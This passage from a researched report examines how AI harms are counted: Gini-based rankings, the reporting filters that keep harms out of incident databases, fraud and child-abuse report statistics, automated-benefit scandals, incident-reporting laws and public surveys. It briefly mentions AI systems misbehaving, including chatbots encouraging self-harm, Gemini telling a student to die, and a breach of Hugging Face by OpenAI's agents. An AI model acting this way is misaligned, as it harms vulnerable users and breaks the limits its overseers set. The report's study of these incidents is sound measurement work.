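| Financial | 0.306 | 0.542 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.554 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.600 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.626 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.643 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.656 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.658 |

The two columns are in exactly opposite orders. AIH puts malicious content first and environmental harm last, and the volume-Gini does the reverse.

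Neither column measures how severe a type of harm is when it happens. The AIH values here combine severity with how often the harm appears in the AIID, because they cover all 1,498 incidents, including the many that did not involve that type of harm. In this calculation, where 0 counts as a sixth level, a type of harm rated 1 for every incident would score 0.25, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. Physical harm scores only slightly higher because few incidents injured anyone, although some of those incidents killed people. For inferred harm, the order changes again, with financial harm first.

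### A test with four incidents

An obvious objection to ranking harms by a Gini index is that it measures how unequal the severities are rather than how high they are. If severity scores are treated as ordinary numbers, four incidents scored 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a Gini index of 0.375, while four incidents all scored 5 have a Gini index of 0. The second set is clearly worse but would rank last.

The effect on each proposal depends on its design. The table below shows three measures for the two sets and for a third set of four trivial incidents. The last column uses the distance-Gini with only one kind of rating, to keep the sums short.

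| Severities | Gini of the severities | AIH | Gini of the counts at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

AIH passes the test because it gives four severe incidents the highest score. Vei and colleagues call it a "pseudo-Gini" and a measure of concentration, but by concentration they mean the clustering of cases at the top of the severity scale. For data with numerical severities, they recommend the ordinary Gini index, and the objection does apply to that advice. They give the MIT tracker's ratings as an example of such data.

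The zonoid method avoids the original form of the objection because it compares the number of incidents at each severity level instead of the severities themselves. The set 5, 5, 5, 5 has counts of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, which are very unequal, so the index is high. But the set 1, 1, 1, 1 has counts of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and gets the same score. The index measures how concentrated the incidents are at any level, and does not depend on the order of the levels.

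Environmental harm comes first because nearly every incident in the tracker has a negligible rating for it, which gives it a relative distance-Gini of 0.461. The score would be 0.462 if every incident had the same level for all three kinds of rating, whatever that level was. Malicious content comes last because its ratings are more spread out, with more incidents at the higher levels.

Giudici and colleagues write that higher values of their indices do not by themselves indicate greater severity, higher prevalence, more people affected or greater importance to society. But they suggest that the types of harm with the highest values may deserve a closer look when authorities set priorities, and they advise considering AIH as well. Environmental harm is one of these types, though it has almost no recorded damage.

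## Which harms never reach the databases

An AI harm enters an incident database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens in a way that someone can notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognizes that AI played a part.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
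4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

They expect sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced English speakers to be the most likely to reach the databases, and slow harm to marginalized or remote communities to be the least likely.

### How the filters can reverse a ranking

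A harm has to pass all six filters, so the chances multiply. Suppose that a country has 100 dramatic AI harms in a year, such as serious crashes, and 50,000 quiet ones, such as wrongly refused loans. At each filter, a dramatic harm has a 0.9 probability of getting through and a quiet one has a 0.3 probability. The expected numbers of database entries are:

Dramatic harms: 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 53

Quiet harms: 50,000 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 36

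The quiet harms are 500 times as common but have fewer entries, so a ranking by entries puts them second.

The filters can also distort trends. If a quiet harm's chance of passing each filter rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the database would gain about 205 entries a year instead of 36, even if the number of refusals stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues prefer comparing two periods to trusting absolute numbers, because a stable bias cancels out. That works only if the filters stay the same, and small changes at several filters multiply into a large change in the count.

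These probabilities are invented. Nobody seems to have measured all six for any real harm, so the example shows only that a reversal can happen.

### Harms that nobody notices or connects with AI

People who don't know that software made a decision about them cannot report it. A rejected rental applicant may not be told the score behind the refusal and cannot see how the same software treated other applicants. Researchers therefore use audits to look for hidden discrimination.

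Companies monitor their own systems but miss some problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, which engineers can look for. But Sidhu and colleagues write that when effects are spread thinly over many people, the provider may see no signal, and detection depends entirely on reports from those affected.

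Private conversations are especially hard to see from outside. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. The AIID's 12 matching entries cover at most 110,025 cases. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but even if it were ten times too high, most of the conversations would still be missing from the database.

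Other victims know that someone harmed them but not that AI was involved. A man who sends money after a call from his "grandson" may never learn that software cloned the voice. Even the cases that reach a database are often incompletely documented. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections into 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, they could not name any organization that provided or deployed the AI system.

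A harm also needs a record to reach a database, but few people record their phone calls, and users delete chats. System logs could help, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging what users do raises privacy concerns. Mengesha and colleagues describe a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

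### What victims and companies keep to themselves

Many victims have good reasons to keep quiet. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself may feel ashamed, or fear that a complaint will draw more attention to it. A worker may need a lawyer to challenge an automated dismissal, and the case may end in a settlement that forbids her to talk about it. Fraud victims seldom complain to the authorities. Children depend on adults to speak for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children but had no accounts from the children themselves.

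The company that runs a system often knows the most about its failures, but it may have little reason to publish them. In an essay on the project's website, the founder of the AI Incident Database writes that the project is probably at an impasse unless companies get their lawyers and engineers to work together more closely.

Companies have to write about their problems in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could confidently link to a US-listed company, which left 307 incidents at 21 companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

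| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check that their searches hadn't missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found none.

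The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, which is too few to tell whether severity affects disclosure.

The companies may still have complied with the law, which requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. One person's injury rarely changes the value of a very large company. The study can't show how many harms the AIID lacks, because it covered only incidents already in the database. But it does show that these filings are a poor substitute for news coverage. If journalists had missed all 307 incidents, the filings would have revealed four of them, plus a few lawsuits.

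Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with more cases. Of 1,901 incidents that they matched to SEC filings, the companies themselves reported 33, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned even the *type* of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to the hospital, but Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mention no AI harm.

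Companies never disclosed the type of risk involved in 78% of incidents that harmed society as a whole, compared with 41% of those that harmed individuals or organizations. The figure was 98% for incidents that damaged the information environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In one such case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies don't disclose these risks because the harm rarely gives any one person a legal claim and so costs the company little. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not observe the costs.

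### Language, country and slow harm

AI harms can be reported in the media and still be missing from the databases. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database (AIID), and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. The OECD monitor covers more of the world's press, but it relies on "reputable international news outlets", so it will probably miss a story that appears only on local radio.

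Nobody seems to have taken a set of known AI harms from a non-English-speaking country and checked how many are in the databases, so it is hard to say how much the databases miss from such countries. Counting entries by country would not be enough, because AIAAIC files some cases under "Global", including those that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) selected for analysis. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much people in each country use AI.

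The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases contain too many cases about large, English-speaking organizations. But the biggest companies have the most users, so part of their share probably reflects a higher number of actual incidents.

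The last filter is the database's own definition of an incident. AIAAIC's, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public", which seems to rule out most gradual harm before an editor looks at the evidence. Mengesha and colleagues connect this problem with "slow violence", a term from Rob Nixon's 2011 book on environmental damage to the poor. It refers to harm that builds up gradually and out of sight. A 2025 article by Teo applies the idea to AI and human rights. If a scheduling system makes thousands of workers' hours slightly less predictable every month, for example, there may never be a newsworthy event.

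Slow harms that do reach the databases tend to arrive late. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a database listed for an incident with the date the harm began, where they knew both. The listed date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days later. The most recent year will therefore look safer than it was, especially for harms that take time to show.

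Harms to workers show how scope and capture combine. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, reviewed the 721 incidents in the AIID as of August 2024. The database had no direct way to filter for workers, so he searched the news reports for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". This returned 126 incidents, and he judged that 57 involved harm or risk to workers. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant. His rules were strict (he excluded errors in unemployment benefits, for example), so other counts are defensible. But a policymaker who wanted to know how AI affects workers would have had to do the same searches, and would have found only the cases that reporters chose to cover.

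### Cases that get too much attention

The filters also make some cases more likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues say that a case is very likely to enter a database if a US chatbot produces something shocking, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. The message was disturbing, and recording it was reasonable. But a million duller wrong answers, some of them harmful to the people who believed them, would attract less coverage.

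News coverage also tends to shrink as a type of harm becomes familiar, so a harm can become more common while its database entries level off. The first lawyer to file a brief with invented cases was international news, but the five-hundredth may get a paragraph in a local paper. Jiao and colleagues note a similar bias in their cases involving children, since the press favors socially alarming events over harm that builds up slowly.

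Some database entries describe harm that hasn't happened. Ledford found 600 US entries in the OECD monitor from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers as affected. The monitor marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of entries in the whole database. The OECD has since changed its method, so the current share may differ. Researchers can also exaggerate harm. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether an incident had caused harm, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered badly.

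Duplicate entries can also push a count above the true number of harms, so that it is no longer a lower bound. This is mainly a risk for dramatic harms, because so many quiet ones go unreported. In the invented example, 53 of the 100 dramatic harms reached the database. If the software split each of them into two entries, the database would contain 106 entries for 100 harms.

### Estimating the cases on no list

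Statisticians have a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. It is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. With two lists of incidents, the estimate is:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases on the two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, in which case the first list should contain about the same share of the second list's cases as it does of all cases.

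Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 24 are in both. Together they contain 76 different incidents. The first database has 24 of the second one's 40, or 60%, so its 60 incidents should be about 60% of the total. That makes the total about 100, with about 24 incidents in neither database.

Epidemiologists use more elaborate versions of this method to correct disease counts. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applies it to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The correction raised the annual rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 for those who had deployed, but only from 0.38 to 0.44 for those who had not. The ratio between the two groups' rates rose from 1.5 to about 1.7, so uneven reporting had hidden part of the difference. The method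 isn't very precise, though. Six versions of it gave estimates ranging from 40 to 53 cases among deployed personnel.

For AI incidents, the main problem is that the three major databases are not independent, because they all rely on the news. Suppose there were really 1,000 harms in the example above, journalists covered 100 of them, and each database recorded some of those 100. The formula would still estimate a total of 100, the number of harms in the news, because the other 900 had no chance of appearing on either list.

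Other errors push the estimate up. If two databases specialize in different countries or topics, few cases will appear in both, and a small *m* makes *N* large. *m* will also be too small if an analyst fails to notice that two entries describe the same incident. Allmendinger and colleagues set their software to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, since a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for an archive, but in a capture-recapture estimate it would inflate the number of missing incidents.

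No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The closest work is probably *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), an attempt to count AI agents' actions that are missing from incomplete logs, but it uses only synthetic data. A better example to follow might be *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which combines several reporting systems to estimate both how many fatal incidents went unreported and how many people died in them. AI researchers would need both numbers too, since one database entry may cover one victim or thousands. They would also need at least one list that doesn't come from the news, such as a regulator's complaint files, and that list would have to show which cases involved AI.

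## Complaints, official inquiries and mandatory reports

Victims file complaints directly with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so its records don't depend on news coverage. Its figures for 2025 separate out complaints that mention AI. Governments have also investigated some of their own automated decisions that went wrong, and new laws require AI companies to report certain incidents. Records from both could supplement the incident databases.

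### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Of these complaints, 4,356 (6%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $632 million (7%) of the losses. For the same year, Mengesha and colleagues found only 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Across all types of crime, 22,364 complaints to IC3 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

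The "AI Related" label means only that a complaint refers to AI. A complaint about losing money on a fake platform that advertised an "AI trading bot" could get the label even if the scammers used no AI, while a complaint from someone who unknowingly spent weeks confiding in a language model would not. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and $8.65 billion as evidence that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most of the scams involved no AI. The annual report has no AI figures for earlier years, so it can't show a trend.

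Even within the labeled complaints, the order of the harms depends on the unit:

| Type of crime (AI-related complaints only) | Complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $1,900 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |

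Extortion ranks second by complaints and fourteenth by losses, while business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, ranks fourteenth by complaints and second by losses. Financial loss is an especially poor measure of the harm from extortion. The center received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, whether or not they involved AI, and a teenager who pays a blackmailer $100 may suffer far more than the sum suggests.

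Victims reported losing just over $5 million to much-publicized "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. That is less than 1% of what victims reported losing to AI-related investment fraud.

### From complaints to victims

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017 to estimate how many fraud victims complain. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends, usually the seller or their bank. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies.

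If 4.8% of victims complain, each complaint represents about 21 victims (1 ÷ 0.048), and the 4,356 complaints would represent about 91,000 people. This estimate rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

The newest survey predates today's generative AI, but that may not matter much, since Anderson found little change in complaint rates over the 12 years. The variation between types of fraud is a more serious problem. Under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained, compared with around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud. At 20%, the 4,356 complaints would represent about 22,000 victims, and at 1% about 436,000. People who lose $145,000 are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $40 on diet pills, so 21 may be too high a multiplier for investment fraud.

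However, the 4.8% covers all agencies and Better Business Bureaus together, not just the FBI. Less than 1% of the surveyed victims had complained to a state or federal authority, so the right multiplier for a single federal agency could be above 100.

Multiplying the losses also assumes that victims who stay silent lose as much on average as those who complain. Twenty-one times $632 million is about $13 billion, but if victims are most likely to report the largest losses, the true figure is much lower. The FTC (2025) faced the same problem in estimating fraud against people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024. The agency put the real cost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on its assumptions about underreporting, and acknowledged that underreporting of large losses is not well understood.

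Complaints can help show where fraud is concentrated, even when they don't reliably show how many people it affects. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, Raval obtained lists of victims from four law enforcement cases and found several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. But areas with more victims had higher complaint rates.

### One company and 1.1 million reports

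Complaints or reports can also rise sharply because one organization changes how it reports. US technology companies must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) about suspected child sexual abuse material on their services. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page.

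Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, nearly three-quarters of the total. The company had been checking its AI training data for matches with known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* examines the figures for the first half of 2025, when Amazon filed 380,000 of 485,000 reports. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

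The confusion began with a checkbox labeled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. A company might tick it because a user had made or tried to make an abusive image, or because an old photograph of a real child had turned up in training data. Amazon also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, which by its own account produced many false positives, so some of the files may not have shown abuse. For six months, according to Pfefferkorn, journalists and at least one Senate press release described the total as a surge in AI-generated imagery.

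NCMEC could do little with the reports. Its CyberTipline director, Fallon McNulty, said Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Engadget reported Amazon's reply that its scans of training data cannot provide the same detail as its consumer services, and that it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material.

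NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides the remaining reports as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data (companies other than Amazon AI Services) | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users uploading images with text prompts to try to generate it | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI tools to abuse files without prompts | 145,000+ |
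| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000+ |

These rows add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the 2024 total, so the increase seems large but much smaller than 22-fold. Growth outside Amazon may have been higher, because the 2024 total may include some or all of the 30,759 reports that Amazon AI Services filed that year.

It is harder to tell how many of the 330,000 reports involve new AI-generated abuse. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. But the fourth row is by far the largest, and NCMEC describes it inconsistently. One page refers to users altering or manipulating abuse files, and another to users who "engage or alter" them, which might include someone who uploaded a file without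 requesting anything. The narrowest count is the 7,000 in the second row.

The checkbox also misses cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. File counts don't measure the number of victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimized with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025, but that figure covers only identified children.

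NCMEC says Amazon's reports became more useful in early 2026. If the company also raises its threshold for a match, the 2026 total could fall sharply while the abuse of children with AI continues to grow.

### Inquiries into automated decisions

People who lose a benefit because of a faulty system may never file a complaint, but the agency that took their money usually has a record of them. Court cases and public inquiries can make those records public.

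Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. If people couldn't explain the difference, the government declared a debt and could take the money from their tax refunds or bank accounts.

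Beach (2026) approved new compensation in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The judge wrote that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

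There is still no single count of Robodebt victims after a royal commission and years of litigation. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number at more than 500,000. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new A$475 million in compensation. Counting only the people who came forward for compensation would miss more than two-thirds of those with unlawful debts.

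Robodebt's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Debts that relied only on income averaging had no legal basis, so all of them were wrong by that standard, though some of the people charged may still have owed money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that in 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. This reversed much of the financial harm but left the true overpayments unknown.

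From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. People found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff, for a total of about 44,000 false accusations. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

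In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros, from families it had wrongly accused. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognized more than 40,000. An error rate like Michigan's would be misleading here because officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so a parent could have made a real mistake and still suffered a serious injustice.

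In 2025, the UK tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after travel records suggested they had left the country. Some records showed a departure but no return, so some families lost payments after a holiday. The authority apologized and reviewed the cases.

Some of these systems count as AI only under broad definitions. The EU AI Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, which would rule out Robodebt's averaging and probably also MiDAS and the British data matching. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that learned from earlier cases to help choose which claims to check, so that case fits most definitions, although officials and harsh rules did much of the damage. AIAAIC's broader scope would include all four. Using the strict definition removes most of the victims in this group, even though being wrongly accused harms a claimant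 just as much when the software doesn't use machine learning.

When an agency keeps good records, a single inquiry can use them to count more victims than hundreds of database entries do. The agency had recorded a name and a sum for every Robodebt debt, including the debts of people who paid without complaining. Of the six filters, the debts had already passed recording, and the inquiry forced disclosure.

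But inquiries are rare and slow. Australians received the improved settlement almost 11 years after Robodebt began, and only because the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. Governments also tend to investigate scandals that are already public. A private lender that wrongly refused loans to as many people might never face an inquiry, so these cases show how large such a harm can become but not how common it is.

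### What AI companies have to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, since companies would have to report harms before a scandal. However, most current laws concern either particular high-risk uses or the few companies that build the most advanced models.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring tools | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days |
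| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | Usually 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU rules cover the most ordinary harms, but not all of the rules are in effect. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was due to follow on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the underlying rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Few Article 73 reports should therefore exist so far, and the public may not see any that are filed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles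 go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a critical safety incident as harm from a "catastrophic risk", or certain security breaches, losses of control and deception by a model. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Reports of individual incidents stay confidential, but the state must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

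New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes this requirement as a first for a state. Auditors might find incidents that a company failed to report, but only at the same few companies.

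Some ordinary harms show how much these laws leave out:

| Harm | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer uses a cloned voice to take $20,000 from a retiree | Probably not | No |
| A student makes a fake nude image of a classmate | Probably not | No |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects women | Yes, once the rules apply | No |
| A chatbot encourages one user's suicide | Possibly, if a systemic-risk model is behind it | Probably not |

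The ten hypothetical deaths from bad medical advice in case C would also be too few to meet California's catastrophic threshold. Robodebt caused more than A$1 billion in unlawful claims, but no frontier developer was involved. A ranking based on reports under the state laws would therefore include almost no fraud, sexual deepfakes or wrongful benefit decisions, however common they became.

The thresholds can exclude even the incidents that worry frontier regulators most. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said a 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not have to be reported. It recommends that reporting regimes also cover near misses and include independent investigations. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that coverage under New York's law depends on the computing power and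 money used to train a model. They would base it on how much autonomy a system has and where people use it, and have companies at every stage of the supply chain report incidents. Reporting across the supply chain would help with openly available models, whose original developers often can't see what happens after release.

US federal agencies have also concentrated on losses of control. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that voluntary guidance from October 2026 covers serious uninstructed actions by AI agents, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. Such reports should help engineers learn from failures, but many will describe no realized harm.

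Broader reporting duties can work. US regulators already collect and publish crash reports for automated vehicles, and a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required online platforms to report suspected child sex trafficking. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) says platforms sent it 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the new duty. NCMEC regards the higher figure as closer to the real scale of the crime. If AI companies have to report ordinary harms, the first years of data will probably show a similar jump, and most of the increase may be harm that was already happening.

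## Asking people what has happened to them

Complaints and mandatory reports cover only the harms that somebody reports. Surveys can also reach people who never told anyone what happened to them. If researchers choose the sample at random, the share of people who say they were harmed is an estimate of prevalence, which incident databases can't provide. Other researchers collect accounts that people volunteer in online posts or through a support group's website. These accounts can reveal harms that survey designers have not thought to ask about.

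### Two-thirds of the UK public

In late 2024 two UK research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents about AI. They published the results in March 2025 as *How do people feel about AI?*. The sampling was good. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 62% of the 5,650 people invited from a randomly recruited panel took part. Of the 3,513 respondents, 222 answered by phone instead of online, some because they don't use the internet.

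The question on harm covered four "types of online harms that may have been AI-generated":

| Type of harm | Share of UK adults reporting it |
|---|---|
| False information | 61% |
| Financial fraud or scams | 58% |
| Deepfake images or video clips | 58% |
| Content promoting violence, abuse or hate | 39% |

The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 67% of respondents had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times.

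That doesn't mean AI has harmed two-thirds of the UK public, because the words "may have been" allowed respondents to include content that had nothing to do with AI. For each type of content, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether AI had generated it. The report also uses "experienced", "encountered" and "exposure" for the same answers, so someone who scrolled past an obvious fake counts the same as someone who lost their savings.

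False information usually does damage only if a person sees it, believes it and acts on it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes an AI-generated article from December 2025 that falsely reported that the financial expert Martin Lewis had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency platform. The article encouraged his followers to use the platform, and some readers' responses suggested that they intended to. Those readers were much closer to harm than those who only saw the article, but they had not necessarily lost any money yet.

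Exposure can be much more common than loss. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a US survey not specific to AI, 92% of adults said they encountered scam attempts at least once a month, but only 17% said they had ever lost money to a scammer.

The UK researchers oversampled groups that surveys often miss. Their sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian respondents and 198 Black respondents. They had wanted at least 380 from each ethnic group, but the panel had only 353 Black members. The published results break down harms by age and sex but not by income, digital skills or ethnicity, although other researchers could calculate those differences from the survey data.

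Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% reported deepfakes and 81% false information. Those aged 65 to 74 most often reported fraud (57%) and false information (53%). Men reported all four types more often than women. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that some women may see less harmful content because they have stopped sharing photos or opinions online. If so, the survey shows them as less exposed without recording that they stopped sharing.

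The question also left out wrongful decisions, crashes and bad advice. The researchers did not ask whether people had direct experience of AI in areas such as lending, because most people would probably find it hard to say. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% of AI that assesses whether a borrower will repay. A survey can't measure the harm from a system if its victims don't know that the system exists.

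In a later talk, *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia listed two waves of the survey, but the published harm figures come only from the second, so they show no trend. Surveys elsewhere have similar problems with wording. Microsoft's *2025 Global Online Safety Survey* (2025), which questioned 14,800 teenagers and adults in 15 countries in mid-2024, put exposure to misinformation or disinformation at 47%. That figure includes exposure that did not involve AI.

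In Malwarebytes' *88% of people struggle to tell what's real online* (2026), half of 1,500 adults in five countries said they had experienced AI fraud or a scam. This could mean receiving a highly personalized scam message or being misled by AI-generated photos of a product. Malwarebytes sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

### Sexual deepfakes of adults and children

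Exposure is a smaller problem in surveys of people who appear in sexual deepfakes, because making such an image without consent wrongs the person in it even if nobody believes it is real. The surveys must still separate people who appear in the images from those who have only seen or heard of the images. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, reports that little research covers prevalence and that many researchers combine deepfakes with other abuse, such as sharing real intimate photos.

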